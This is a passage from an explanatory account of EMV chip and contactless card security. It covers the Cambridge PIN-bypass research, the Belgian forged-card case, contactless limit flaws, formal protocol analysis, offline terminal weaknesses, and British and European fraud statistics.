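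The weakness affected only PINs checked by the card. The attack therefore did not work at British cash machines, which sent the PIN to the issuer to check. It also did not apply to the Swiss and German cards that the researchers tested, which called for a signature or a PIN checked by the issuer, although a thief could still have forged the signature.

### The check that issuers did not make

An issuer could have exposed the fraud by comparing the terminal's record of the PIN check with the card's. The British standard for messages between terminals and acquirers required terminals to send both. The payments succeeded, so issuers were not making the comparison, or at least not acting on it.

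Murdoch and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The data may have been lost or corrupted between the acquirer and the issuer, though industry experts disagreed about this. Or some terminals may have filled in their record wrongly, in which case a strict comparison would have meant refusing too many honest customers.

Even a comparison would have been incomplete if someone could alter the terminal's record before it reached the issuer. The researchers proposed that cards request this record and include it in the data covered by the cryptogram, so that any later change would make the cryptogram invalid. Of the many cards they examined, only one requested the record, and they could not tell whether its issuer used it. Replacing the other cards would have taken years. Issuers could also have solved the problem by checking the PIN themselves, but Britain's shop terminals did not support this.

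Responsibility for the comparison was unclear. The core EMV specifications ran to 707 pages, with another 2,126 on testing, but did not cover the issuer's own checks. Schneier (2010), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*, quotes Ross Anderson, one of the Cambridge researchers, as saying that of the many specifications involved, "none take responsibility for listing what back-end checks are needed". Anderson believed that hundreds of issuers had each got the checks wrong while assuming that the common standard had covered everything.

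### The banks' reply

The researchers warned the industry in early December 2009 and published two months later. Murdoch recalls the response in *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, an article on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze. The UK Cards Association, the industry's trade body, said such a complicated method "will never present a real threat to our customers' cards". EMVCo said the full payment process already included suitable countermeasures.

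Others in the industry objected that the equipment was bulky and that thieves would have little time before the owner reported the card stolen. Murdoch and colleagues replied that criminals already built small devices for stealing card data, some more complex than this one. They also pointed out that banks had introduced PINs to stop thieves using stolen cards. Banks would have had little reason to pay for PINs if the time before a report were too short to matter.

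A better objection was that the customer would not have to pay, because the card's record would show that no PIN had been checked. This was true only if the bank kept and produced that record. In nearly all the disputes where the researchers had helped customers, the bank was extremely reluctant to release such evidence and relied on summaries or printed receipts. Banks commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days.

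In one case, a bank refused to refund a customer whose card had been stolen while they were on holiday, because its records indicated that the thief had used the PIN. The customer obtained the merchant's receipts, which happened to include the TVR. The researchers decoded it and found that the merchant had accepted a signature instead, and the customer then got a refund. The case shows how an issuer can reach the wrong conclusion when it relies on a summary, although the thief did not use the PIN attack.

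The experiments proved that the attack worked but not how often thieves had used it. Many customers had told the researchers that thieves used their cards soon after stealing them, even though these customers had never disclosed their PINs. The attack could explain some of these cases, but the thieves could also have watched the customers enter their PINs.

### The forged cards found in Belgium

Criminals exploited the weakness. In May 2011 the French bank card group noticed that people in Belgium were using about a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes the forensic investigation that a court ordered. Investigators found that each forgery contained two chips. One came from a stolen card, and the other sat between that chip and the terminal. The gang had fitted both into the body of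 another stolen card.

The investigators used X-rays, microscopes and measurements of the chips' power consumption. In slides on the case, Ferradi shows that the second chip answered the PIN check without passing it on. The card number and owner's name in the electronic data also differed from those embossed on the plastic. The work took three months, partly because the gang had protected its software against examination.

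Ferradi reports that the fraud involved 40 modified cards and 7,000 transactions, with a net loss of less than €600,000. Each card was used for an average of 175 transactions, about fifteen times the average for misused cards in Barclaycard's 1990 survey. The average loss was less than €15,000 per card, or €86 per transaction.

The gang was still using cards months after they were stolen, which the PIN weakness alone does not explain. Most owners had presumably reported the thefts by then, so the issuers would probably have refused payments sent online. In Bentham's Gaze, Murdoch reports that the gang's software also kept the transaction count constant so that velocity checking would not force the terminal online, a technique his own team had not considered. He adds that it would not have worked in Britain, where terminals sent almost every payment to the bank.

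Random selection should still have sent some payments online. If each referral had ended a card's use, an average of 175 successful payments would imply a referral rate of about 1 in 176, far below the 10 per cent used in the earlier examples. The terminals may have selected payments very rarely, or not at all. The gang could also have tried again elsewhere after a refusal, and issuers may have approved some payments before the owners reported the thefts. The published totals do not show which explanation is right.

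According to SecurityWeek, investigators compared the times and places of the payments with the identity numbers of nearby SIM cards, which led them to a 25-year-old woman. Police later arrested other members of the gang, including the engineer who had made the cards.

It is unclear whether the gang learned the method from academics, despite the title of the forensic study. The Cambridge paper appeared fifteen months before the discovery in Belgium, which left enough time to develop the cards. But Murdoch notes in Bentham's Gaze that the gang's engineering was more advanced than his team's and that the UK Cards Association said the industry already knew of the weakness. He also heard privately that the paper had prompted banks to look for signs of the attack, so the paper may have exposed a fraud already under way.

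Murdoch reports that the French investigators developed, tested and deployed two countermeasures within a week. Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards* quotes them as saying that a new authentication mode and protections in the network had stopped the attack. But Murdoch wrote in 2015 that his team's demonstrations still worked in Britain, so British banks could not have widely adopted the same changes.

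The Cambridge demonstration of the attack used equipment that filled a backpack, but the Belgian gang fitted its version inside a card. Hofmeier and colleagues call the attack impractical because its bulky, wired equipment is hard to hide, which fairly describes the Cambridge version but not the gang's. In 2020, Basin and colleagues still found the weakness in old cards that supported neither dynamic signatures nor PIN checks by the issuer.

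## Contactless payments and limits that failed, 2007 to 2025

Contactless cards reached Britain in 2007. A customer holds the card near the reader for less than a second and, if the sum is small, enters no PIN. A thief can do the same with a stolen card, so banks and regulators limited the size of each contactless payment and the total allowed between PIN checks. From 2014 onwards, researchers found cards and terminals on which such limits failed. In one experiment, a shop terminal accepted £25,000 offline with no genuine card present.

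### Less time and no PIN

An inserted chip card stays in the terminal until the payment is complete, but a contactless card has to finish the exchange before the customer moves it away. Hofmeier and colleagues explain that Visa shortened its contactless procedure for this reason. A Visa contactless payment usually includes either the terminal's offline signature check or online authorization, but rarely both. Mastercard's procedure stayed closer to the one for inserted cards.

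These differences made the standard much longer. In *Harvesting High Value Foreign Currency Transactions from EMV Contactless Credit Cards*, Emms, Arief and colleagues (2014) counted 765 pages of specifications for inserted cards and 2,392 for inserted and contactless cards together. Inserted cards had a single payment procedure, while contactless cards had seven, one for each card network.

Emms and colleagues, who worked at Newcastle University, describe the limits on British contactless cards at the time:

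- A single contactless payment could not exceed £20.
- After five contactless payments in a row, the customer had to insert the card and enter the PIN.
- The card had an allowance for offline approval. In tests, Visa credit cards approved up to £85 in total before the allowance ran out, and Visa debit cards up to £45.

The PIN rules capped the loss on a stolen card at five payments of £20, or £100. The offline allowance capped the total of offline payments at £85 on a credit card and £45 on a debit card. If the allowance was unused, a thief making £20 payments at a terminal that approved them offline could make four with a credit card but only two with a debit card. The next payment had to go online, where the issuer could refuse it if the owner had reported the theft.

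Phones changed cardholder verification again. The owner unlocks the phone with a fingerprint, a face scan or a code, and the phone sends confirmation to the terminal. The terminal can then accept a payment above the no-PIN limit without a PIN, but it has to rely on the phone's check.

### The European and British rules on skipping the PIN

Since 2007, European law has also come to govern the no-PIN limit. European Union rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, meaning at least two independent proofs, such as a card and its PIN, but they exempt small contactless payments. *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, describes the EU exemption as of March 2025. The exemption then covered single payments of up to €50, with further limits of €150 in total and five payments in a row. The EU was already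 revising the underlying legislation.

Britain adopted the rule as an EU member state and raised the amounts after it left. Until April 2020, the industry's usual limit was £30, below a legal maximum worth about £45. In 2021 the regulator raised the legal limit for a single payment to £100. Banks also had to require authentication after either a total of £300 or five payments in a row, and could choose which of these limits to apply.

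If a bank counted only payments, a thief could take £500 in five payments of £100 without a PIN. If it counted only money, the thief was limited to £300, but an honest customer could buy a hundred coffees at £3 each before having to enter a PIN. Read literally, however, the rule applied the £300 limit only to previous payments, so it allowed a fourth payment of £100 after the first three had reached the total.

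On 18 December 2025 the regulator removed all of these figures. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), in force since 19 March 2026, let a bank skip strong authentication for any contactless payment it identifies "as posing a low level of risk". A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document* adds that firms changing their limits should take reasonable steps to make sure customers understand the effects.

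Little changed in shops at first. In *Contactless cards information*, UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, still gives limits of £100 per payment and £300 in total between PIN checks, and tells most customers to expect no immediate change. Banks must still reimburse customers for unauthorised payments on lost or stolen cards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025). A bank that sets its limit too high therefore pays for much of the resulting fraud. This is better than the arrangement in the voucher era, when acquirers negotiated floor limits and issuers bore most of the losses on payments below them.

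The new rule probably suits payments approved online better than those approved offline. An issuer that receives a payment request can compare it with the customer's usual spending. A terminal approving a payment offline can use only the settings and counters stored in the card and terminal, so fixed limits will probably remain useful for offline payments.

### A limit that worked in only one currency

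Emms and colleagues found the flaw by trying to write Visa's contactless procedure in formal mathematical notation. They could not complete the part about currency because the standard required the card to include the currency in its application cryptogram but did not specify what should happen when the terminal's currency differed from the card's. They therefore tested British cards, using software on an Android phone that imitated a shop terminal.

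| Card | Payments in pounds | Payments in euros or dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Visa credit | Approved offline up to £85 in total | Approved offline up to 999,999.99 |
| Visa debit | Approved offline up to £45 in total | Refused |
| Mastercard | Requested online authorization | Requested online authorization |

Many Visa credit cards had no effective limit on contactless payments in a foreign currency, because they would approve up to 999,999.99, the largest amount an EMV payment can express. These payments required neither a PIN nor a connection to the issuer. In tests, each payment took about half a second, and a phone could complete one through a wallet in somebody's pocket.

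A card can't apply a limit in pounds to a sum in euros without an exchange rate. Mastercard's cards referred such payments to the bank, and Visa's debit cards refused them. Visa's credit cards treated them as if they were within the limit and let them through. Lowering the limit would not have fixed this flaw. The designers needed a rule for amounts that the card could not compare with the limit.

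The experiment stopped before any money was transferred. To profit, a criminal would have had to submit the recorded payments through a merchant account. Emms and colleagues built software for that step but did not test it on a live bank. They expected criminals to choose sums of €100 to €200, because larger sums might exceed the victim's balance or attract the bank's attention. Hofmeier and colleagues consider it unclear whether the attack is practical, and wonder whether a thief would do better simply to take a stolen card abroad.

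Emms and colleagues proposed that future cards either send foreign-currency contactless payments online or require the customer to insert the card and enter the PIN. Existing cards already had both functions. When Basin and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment for their 2020 study, every modern card they tested required a PIN for large sums in both domestic and foreign currencies. Issuers had therefore probably closed the gap on newer cards, but the study tested only a sample, so some cards of the old type may have remained.

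### An unprotected message about the cardholder

Basin and colleagues at ETH Zurich spent more than six months turning the EMV standard into a model for Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Tamarin takes a model and a property that ought to hold, and looks for either a proof of the property or a sequence of messages that violates it. It assumes an adversary who can read, block and change messages but cannot break the encryption. Earlier models of EMV had treated the terminal and the issuer as one party, so they did not capture the main difficulty of offline approval, which is that the terminal cannot check the cryptogram.

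The analysis exposed a flaw in Visa's contactless procedure. In payments without an offline signature, an attacker could alter the message that indicates to the terminal whether a phone has verified its owner. During a payment with a plastic card, the altered message could make the terminal skip the PIN, as if a phone had already checked the owner's face or fingerprint. The researchers confirmed the flaw on real terminals with their own cards. One payment, of about $190 in a staffed shop, looked to the cashier like an ordinary phone payment.

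The flaw closely resembles one that Cambridge researchers demonstrated in 2010, in which nothing authenticated a card's reply that the PIN was correct. Again, the issuer had data that could expose the fraud. Hofmeier and colleagues report that the cryptogram covers a field showing whether the payment came from a plastic card or a phone, and whether the phone verified its owner. Mastercard checks this field, but Visa does not.

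In their 2025 survey, Hofmeier and colleagues list 21 flaws in the main form of contactless payment and find that missing authentication is especially common. A single unprotected field can be enough for an attack. The problem arises partly because the terminal's signature check and the issuer's cryptogram check cover different data. In Visa's procedure, the signature protects the card's message that verification took place but not the terminal's request for it, while the cryptogram should protect the request but does not protect the card's message. Since a Visa payment rarely uses both checks, an attacker can often find an unprotected message to alter.

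Adding a check elsewhere in a payment system can stop one attack without fixing the flaw behind it. In 2021 researchers showed that they could make a terminal treat a Mastercard as a Visa card, because the message naming the card's brand was unprotected. Mastercard responded by comparing the brand with the card number on its network, and tests showed that this stopped the attack. But the message remained unprotected, and researchers used it in a different attack in 2023. A network check also comes too late to protect a merchant who has already handed over goods after an offline approval.

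### Payments that the issuer rejects later

Another flaw found with the model affects only offline approval. With a Visa card or an old Mastercard, the signature that the terminal checks does not cover the cryptogram that the issuer checks later. If someone alters the cryptogram on its way to the terminal, the terminal's checks still succeed and the fraudster leaves with the goods. The issuer rejects the payment when the record arrives, so the merchant bears the loss. The fraudster doesn't need a stolen card, because the issuer will not charge the account for a rejected payment.

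Combined data authentication, in which the signature also covers the cryptogram, prevents this. Basin and colleagues proposed changes that merchants' terminals could adopt without replacing cards, and used Tamarin to verify that the changes removed both flaws in the model. They did not test the offline flaw on real terminals, because a successful test would have defrauded a merchant. Their result therefore shows that a terminal can follow the standard and still accept such a payment, but not how many shop terminals would.

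In their survey, Hofmeier and colleagues compare the methods used in this research. Testing on live equipment can prove that a weakness exists in practice, but failed attacks do not prove that the equipment is secure. Researchers who test their own imitation of a terminal avoid harming anyone, but they cannot tell whether a bank would notice the fraud. A formal model can rule out a whole class of attacks, provided that it includes everything relevant. The 2020 model missed the attack that confused card brands because it left out payments that a terminal processed as Visa and the system then forwarded to Mastercard. A model can also contain a combination of settings that no real card uses. Hofmeier and colleagues recommend using live tests and formal models together, although live testing can cause problems for researchers, and terminal providers locked one group's accounts.

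The survey attributes the number of flaws partly to the size of the standard and the need to support older cards, and partly to conflicting interests. A bank may knowingly accept some fraudulent payments if stricter checks would refuse many honest ones. For example, many acquirers had set their action codes so that terminals did not decline a payment offline when the card's signature check failed. Declining these payments would have stopped one known attack, but it might also have turned away customers with genuine cards.

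### Features that firms added separately

Some restrictions on contactless payment come from outside the EMV standard. In *More is Less*, Pavlides, Clee and colleagues (2025), at the universities of Surrey and Birmingham, investigated features that card networks, phone companies and a terminal provider had each added to the standard. They used a terminal from the payment company Square that could defer authorization when it had no connection, which let them separate the terminal's checks from those at the back end (the systems of the card network and the issuer). They first observed which payments the disconnected terminal accepted, then reconnected it to see which ones the back end approved.

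In Britain, Square restricted offline contactless payments to phones, which can verify their owners. The standard had no public method for distinguishing a phone from a plastic card, so Square's terminal checked for a loyalty-card service that phones support and plastic cards do not. But the response was not authenticated, and the researchers got the terminal to accept plastic cards. For small sums this did little harm, because the issuers approved the payments later.

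The same mistake exposed merchants to losses on payments above the no-PIN limit. Mastercard checked whether the customer had passed verification only at the back end, using a field whose meaning it had not published for terminal makers. A disconnected terminal could not make that check, so it accepted large payments from a plastic Mastercard without a PIN. With Visa, the terminal received signed data that contradicted the altered message about verification, but it did not compare the two. In both cases the back end refused the payment after the terminal reconnected, when a thief would already have left.

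Going back online did not always expose the fraud. Google Pay can let people pay at transport gates without unlocking their phones. With a Visa card, it recognised a gate by a setting that other terminals can also use, and Square's shop terminals had begun to use it after a software update. Locked phones could therefore make small payments in a shop. The researchers also made payments above the no-PIN limit from a locked phone by altering the messages about verification. The back end approved both kinds of payment. Visa's network could have detected the problem by checking the type of merchant and the verification data in the cryptogram.

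The £25,000 payment had a different cause from the failures with plastic cards. After the software update, Square's terminal did not verify the signature on Visa payments. The researchers filmed it accepting £25,000 from a phone that imitated a Visa card, with no bank-issued card involved. Unlike the French yes cards, which carried a valid signature copied from a real card, the phone sent an invented signature that a working check would have rejected. The back end later refused the payment because the cryptogram was invalid.

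| Payment at the disconnected terminal | Check that failed or was missing | Result after reconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic card, small sum | Reliable test for a phone | Approved |
| Plastic Mastercard, large sum | Cardholder verification, checked only at the back end | Refused |
| Plastic Visa card, large sum | Comparison with the signed data | Refused |
| Locked phone using Google Pay and Visa, large sum | Comparison with the signed data, and checks at the back end | Approved |
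| Imitation Visa card, £25,000 | Verification of the signature | Refused |

Square told the researchers that differences between American practice and the standard might have contributed to the missing check. Visa cards issued in the United States did not send a signature to terminals with the setting that Square used, although British and European cards did. A terminal that required a signature would therefore have refused genuine American cards. This may explain why the check was missing, but it would not justify accepting a £25,000 payment without proof that the card was genuine.

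The merchant's settings determined how large the payment could be. Square set the offline limit at £100 by default and let merchants raise it to £25,000. At the default, an imitation card could have taken no more than £100 in one payment, because the terminal compares the amount with a limit it stores, and a message from a card can't change either figure. Like any floor limit, however, the limit did not stop somebody from coming back with another imitation card.

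Similar attacks on phones using Mastercard failed. Mastercard's signature covers all the cardholder verification fields, and the terminal must process the signed data to obtain the cryptogram it sends to the issuer. A terminal maker therefore cannot easily leave out the signature check by mistake. With Visa, the terminal receives the cryptogram separately and can complete a payment without checking the signature.

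### Replies from the industry

Square suspended offline contactless payments in Britain while it worked on restricting them to phones. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it fixed the weaknesses that had let plastic cards pay offline and paid the researchers a $5,000 reward. The terminal now checks a field in the card's certificate that shows whether the device can verify its owner. Because the certificate is signed, a fraudster can't change that field without detection.

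Pavlides and colleagues reported the £25,000 payment to Square in May 2024, and the problem was still unfixed when they wrote their paper. Square said it did not believe the later findings represented "an increased risk to sellers and buyers" using offline payments at that time. The researchers rated the impact as high and noted that Square's system gave merchants no way to recover the money or contact the cardholder after a refusal.

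Mastercard told the researchers that it wanted Square to make the fix and planned nothing further. But the researchers believe the weakness could affect other companies' offline terminals, because there is no public specification for checking whether a Mastercard customer has passed verification. They recommended that Mastercard publish the relevant field as part of the EMV standard. Google had not replied to their report about locked phones.

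None of these studies measured fraud. A single successful payment proves that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it, or whether they have used it at all. Square's assessment of the risk could be correct even though the demonstration was sound, for instance if few merchants raise the offline limit or criminals have easier ways to steal. The Belgian gang's forged cards are a reason for caution, because people in the industry had also dismissed the PIN attack as impractical.

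The company is better placed than outside researchers to settle the question, because its servers record which offline payments the back end later declined. It could count those payments and separate the ones declined for invalid cryptograms from those declined for ordinary reasons, such as an empty account. Its statement to the researchers contains no such figures.

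## The move to online approval and what the fraud figures show

In many countries, terminals now send almost every card payment, even small ones, to the issuer for approval. Fast, cheap data lines made this practical, and card networks have since cut many floor limits to zero. If offline approval had been a large source of fraud, losses in shops should have fallen afterwards. In Britain they fell at first but later rose above their old level. Several other things changed in the same years, so the causes are hard to separate.

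### Online-only terminals in the United States

American shops already sent magnetic-stripe payments online when chip cards arrived. Visa (2017) therefore advised American merchants, in its guidance on chip terminals, to keep using those connections and not to support offline approval. The main reason was that online-only terminals are simpler. They need less software and much less testing, and they don't perform offline data authentication, so nobody has to keep verification keys up to date.

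In 2016 Visa simplified the procedure further with Quick Chip, which lets customers remove the card before the issuer's reply arrives. The card then cannot check that the reply came from its issuer. On cards that can approve payments offline, this check protects the count of those payments from a false reset. American cards typically don't allow offline approval, so they don't need this protection.

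The disadvantage of this design is that when the line fails, the terminal cannot tell a genuine card from a copy on its own, and the card refuses any payment that cannot go online. Visa's remedy is deferred authorization. The card produces a cryptogram requesting online approval (an ARQC) before the one that signals refusal (an AAC), so the merchant can send the ARQC when the line returns. If the issuer then declines, the merchant bears the loss.

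Visa suggests that merchants estimate this loss from their usual decline rate and the payments they would expect during an outage. If issuers normally decline 2 per cent of a shop's payments by value, and the shop takes $10,000 while the line is down, it can expect to lose $200. This estimate will be too low if word gets round that the terminals are offline, because people with empty accounts or stolen cards then have a reason to visit. Visa also advises merchants to track the number and total value of each card's purchases during an outage.

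### How a zero limit works in the terminal

With a floor limit of zero, the terminal sets the floor limit bit in the TVR for every purchase, but that bit does not send the payment online by itself. The terminal compares the TVR with three pairs of action codes. Each pair consists of one code that the acquirer loads into the terminal and one that the issuer stores on the card:

- The denial codes mark the bits for which the terminal asks the card to refuse the payment at once.
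- The online codes mark the bits for which it requests online authorization.
- The default codes matter only if the terminal cannot connect. They mark the bits for which it then asks the card to refuse.

A match with either code in a pair is enough to trigger the action. Suppose a customer in New York buys a $3 coffee and only the floor limit bit is set. The bit doesn't match the denial codes, but it matches the acquirer's online code, so the terminal contacts the issuer. If the line is down, the terminal checks the default codes, finds a match with the acquirer's, and requests a decline from the card.

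An acquirer therefore has to set both the limit and the codes. Visa warns that labelling a terminal "online only" in its settings is not enough to make it always try to connect. A zero limit would also have no effect if neither online code included the floor limit bit.

The default codes also determine how much protection the other tests give during an outage. Visa's minimum setting for the acquirer's default code includes the bits for the floor limit, the upper velocity limit and payments the merchant has forced online, but omits those for random selection and the lower velocity limit. If a terminal with a floor limit of 50 uses this code, it may still approve a randomly selected payment of 20 when the line fails, unless the issuer's code is stricter. Someone who could cut the connection would then avoid random selection. This would not work with a floor limit of zero, because every purchase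 would carry the floor limit flag and the terminal would request a decline from the card.

Contactless readers have their own floor limit, which Visa sets at $0 in the United States. The same reader can accept a contactless payment of any size, and at some merchants the customer needs no PIN or signature below $25 or $50.

### How zero limits spread

The change reached different countries at different times. According to Nets' *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023), Visa has required a zero floor limit from all merchants that accept its cards since 18 October 2019, although merchants with special agreements with Nets can keep them. That date cannot apply worldwide, because the United States already had a zero limit in 2017 and the Philippines kept a 2,000-peso limit on domestic payments until 17 October 2020. Visa also raised the amount that customers in the Philippines could spend without a PIN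 or signature, in the same bulletin that announced the change there.

By the autumn of 2019, Visa and Mastercard had cut the floor limit for contactless payments to zero in the United Kingdom, and Visa had done the same in Ireland, according to Worldpay's *Final reminder* (2019), a payment processor's notice to its merchants. The networks monitored compliance and could charge a fee for breaches. NMI, a payment technology company, also gives the British contactless limit as £0 for both networks. Whether a terminal can approve an inserted card offline depends on the acquirer, and only certain categories of merchant can have a limit above zero.

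Other British merchants can defer authorization when the connection fails, but at their own risk. In some versions of NMI's software, deferred payments that do not reach its platform within 24 hours are lost. In a long outage, a merchant could therefore lose payments from honest customers as well as those that issuers would have declined.

### Transit gates and other exemptions

Worldpay lists several exemptions from the British contactless rule. Both networks exempted parking, tolls, charities and public transport, including buses, railways and ferries. Mastercard also exempted vending machines and events. Most of these merchants take small sums, and many have long queues or poor connections.

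A busy station cannot make each passenger wait at the gate for the issuer's approval, so operators such as Transport for London let passengers through first and seek payment afterwards. If the issuer declines, the operator adds the card to a list of blocked cards, and its gates refuse that card next time. Shops kept similar lists of bad cards beside the till, but cashiers seldom checked them, whereas a gate can check its list at every tap. The operator's list can also be much shorter, because it needs only the cards with unpaid fares, not every stolen card in the country.

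On each card, the operator can lose the value of the journeys made before the gates receive the updated list. Travel time limits how many journeys one person can make, and a journey is harder to resell than goods such as a coat. The main remaining risk is that somebody uses many different cards, because each new card gets a first journey before the operator can block it.

Blocking works best when customers come back. It does little for an airline selling drinks on a flight without a connection, because the passenger has landed by the time the issuer declines the payment and may not fly with that airline again. The airline can limit its loss by capping the value of each sale, or try to recover the money from the passenger, whose name it knows.

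The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives a fraud rate that covers some of these merchants. In 2024, fraud made up about 0.01 per cent of the value of card payments exempt from strong customer authentication at unattended transport and parking terminals, compared with 0.007 per cent for all card payments made in person. The first figure is rounded to two decimal places, so the two rates may be much the same. Some of the unattended terminals contact the issuer, and unpaid fares on cards whose owners had run out of money would not count as fraud. The figure is therefore only weak evidence about the cost of letting passengers through before checking with the issuer, but it shows no sign of unusually heavy fraud.

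### Fraud in shops and fraud at a distance

Fraud is far more common in remote payments, such as those made online or by telephone, than in shop payments. The newest French figures come from the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, France's payment security observatory. The European figures cover cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

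| Fraud as a share of the value paid | EEA cards, 2024 | French cards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.007% | 0.011% |
| Contactless | Below 0.005% (small payments without strong authentication) | 0.009% |
| Remote | 0.091% | 0.124% on the internet, 0.322% by telephone or post |
| All cards | 0.033% | 0.047%, including cash withdrawals |

Remote payments account for 83 per cent of European card fraud by value but only 28 per cent of spending. Lost or stolen cards cause 42 per cent of in-person fraud, or about €3 for every €100,000 spent in person. Counterfeit cards cause 11 per cent, or less than €1 per €100,000. Another 38 per cent is recorded as "other", and the EBA and ECB suspect that some banks use this category when they are unsure how to classify a case.

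British figures show a similar pattern. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* puts fraud on British cards at £594.9 million in 2025, or 5.7p for every £100 spent. Remote purchases accounted for about 4.1p of this, lost and stolen cards for 1.1p, and counterfeit cards for 0.05p. Contactless fraud, some of which is also counted under lost and stolen cards, was £46.8 million, or about 0.4p per £100 of all card spending.

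Online approval alone doesn't keep fraud low. Remote payments normally go to the issuer for approval, yet their fraud rate in Europe is 13 times the in-person rate. In a shop, the issuer can check a cryptogram that only the genuine chip could have produced. In an ordinary internet purchase, a thief can type in stolen card details just as the real buyer would. The comparison doesn't precisely measure the chip's effect, because thieves also prefer remote fraud for its convenience and low risk of arrest.

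### British losses before and after the zero limit

UK Finance's yearly figures cover the three full years before Britain's zero contactless limit and the six after it.

| Losses on British cards, £ million | Face to face in British shops | Lost and stolen cards | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 62.8 | 96.3 | 36.9 | 432.3 |
| 2017 | 61.9 | 92.9 | 24.2 | 408.4 |
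| 2018 | 69.8 | 95.1 | 16.3 | 506.4 |
| 2019 | 64.3 | 94.8 | 12.8 | 470.2 |
| 2020 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 8.7 | 452.6 |
| 2021 | 48.3 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 412.5 |
| 2022 | 72.0 | 100.2 | 4.7 | 395.7 |
| 2023 | 88.7 | 104.0 | 4.7 | 360.5 |
| 2024 | 85.3 | 111.7 | 3.9 | 412.5 |
| 2025 | 86.3 | 109.8 | 4.7 | 423.5 |

The first column shows where the fraud took place and the others show how, so the columns overlap and should not be added together.

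Face-to-face losses fell by 24 per cent in 2020, the first full year of the zero limit. The pandemic closed many shops that year, so the limit should not get much of the credit. Losses were above their 2019 level by 2022 and a third above it in 2025.

The later rise does not show that the zero limit failed either. The higher contactless limits of 2020 and 2021 let thieves spend more without a PIN. Card spending also grew, by about 41 per cent between 2019 and 2025, as implied by UK Finance's figures for total losses and the ratio of fraud to spending. If spending in shops grew at the same rate, the share of it lost to fraud fell slightly.

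This estimate is uncertain because the same ratios imply that card spending rose by 41 per cent in 2018 and fell by 23 per cent in 2019, which is hard to believe. Some of the earlier ratios may be wrong or belong to different years. If so, the growth since 2019 might be closer to 30 per cent, and the fraud rate in shops would have risen slightly.

Contactless fraud shows more clearly that referring payments to the issuer does not stop all fraud. It fell by 1 per cent in 2024, the first fall since 2020 according to the business news site TechRound, and rose by 8 per cent in 2025. Because the floor limit was zero for most merchants throughout these years, issuers must have approved most of these fraudulent payments online. If nobody has reported a card stolen, its issuer has little reason to refuse a payment of an ordinary amount.

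The number of fraud cases on lost and stolen cards shows no clear break either. It doubled from about 231,000 in 2016 to 460,000 in 2019, while the average loss halved from £417 to £206. In 2025 there were about 449,000 cases, with an average loss of £244. The large change therefore came before the zero limit. The growth of contactless payment could explain it, because a thief who doesn't know the PIN may still be able to make a few small purchases. However, these totals also include cash withdrawals and remote purchases with stolen cards.

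The rule could also have only a limited effect. British terminals had sent most payments online for years, so it probably changed how relatively few were handled. In 2018, fraud in British shops was £69.8 million, about a tenth of all losses on British cards. Even if all of that fraud had followed offline approvals, preventing it would have cut total losses by only about a tenth.

### Copied cards and the spread of chips

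The American record separates the effect of online authorization from the effect of chips better than the British figures do. American terminals were sending magnetic-stripe payments online before merchants adopted chips, but counterfeit cards still caused a significant share of the country's card fraud, according to industry guidance in the U.S. Payments Forum's *EMV Chargeback Best Practices* (2017). As in Britain in the 1990s, the issuer had little information for telling a good copy of a magnetic stripe from the real card. Chips help the issuer do this because someone who has copied only the stripe cannot produce the chip's cryptogram.

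British losses on counterfeit cards fit this explanation. UK Finance reports that criminals typically use these cards in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN, and attributes the decline since 2008 to the spread of chips in Britain and abroad. The losses fell by 65 per cent between 2016 and 2019, while American merchants were replacing their terminals. Most of that fall came before Britain's zero contactless limit could have had any effect. The published totals do not show how much of the fall took place in the United States, so the link with American chips is plausible but not proven.

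In 2025 the fraud rate on in-person payments with French cards was 0.008 per cent in France, 0.018 per cent elsewhere in the EEA and 0.141 per cent in the rest of the world. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement attributes the high rate outside the EEA to weaker technology, such as magnetic stripes and the paper card imprints that British shops used in the voucher era. Technology may not explain the whole difference, because issuers also find it harder to recognise unusual spending when the customer is travelling, and criminals can take stolen card data to countries with weaker checks.

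### PINs, issuers' checks and liability

Within the EEA in 2024, card payments made without strong customer authentication, such as a card with a PIN, had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. But this comparison combines purchases in shops with those on the internet, where most fraud takes place. Small contactless payments made without a PIN had a fraud rate below 0.005 per cent. This is probably partly because each payment is capped, so a thief gains little from a tap, and only a limited number of payments are allowed between PIN checks.

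UK Finance reports that criminals trick people into revealing one-time codes and use them to add the victims' cards to digital wallets. Each time the criminal pays at a till, the phone can correctly confirm its user's identity, because the mistake happened earlier, when the bank accepted the card into the wallet. In France, the fraud rate on mobile payments fell from 0.016 to 0.009 per cent in 2025, which the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement attributes to stronger checks when cards are added to wallets. Changing a terminal's floor limit would have prevented this kind of fraud only if the issuer recognised the payment as suspicious.

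Issuers could also judge payments better once they received them all. The U.S. Payments Forum advises them to verify the cryptogram, watch for several payments in quick succession and look for purchases that don't fit the customer's history. It considers the card's transaction counter largely irrelevant to a chip payment that goes online. Velocity checking has partly moved from the card to the issuer, which can consider the amounts, times and places of payments as well as their number.

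UK Finance reports that the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, or 69 per cent of the fraud attempted, up from 62 per cent in 2019. Much of the improvement may come from issuers' scoring, in which software rates the risk of each payment. However, these figures combine shop and remote purchases, and they rely on the industry's own estimate of what criminals would otherwise have taken. Scoring and online authorization are also not fully separate explanations. Some of the benefit of scoring depends on the zero floor limit, because an issuer can refuse a suspicious payment at the till only if the terminal sends it for approval.

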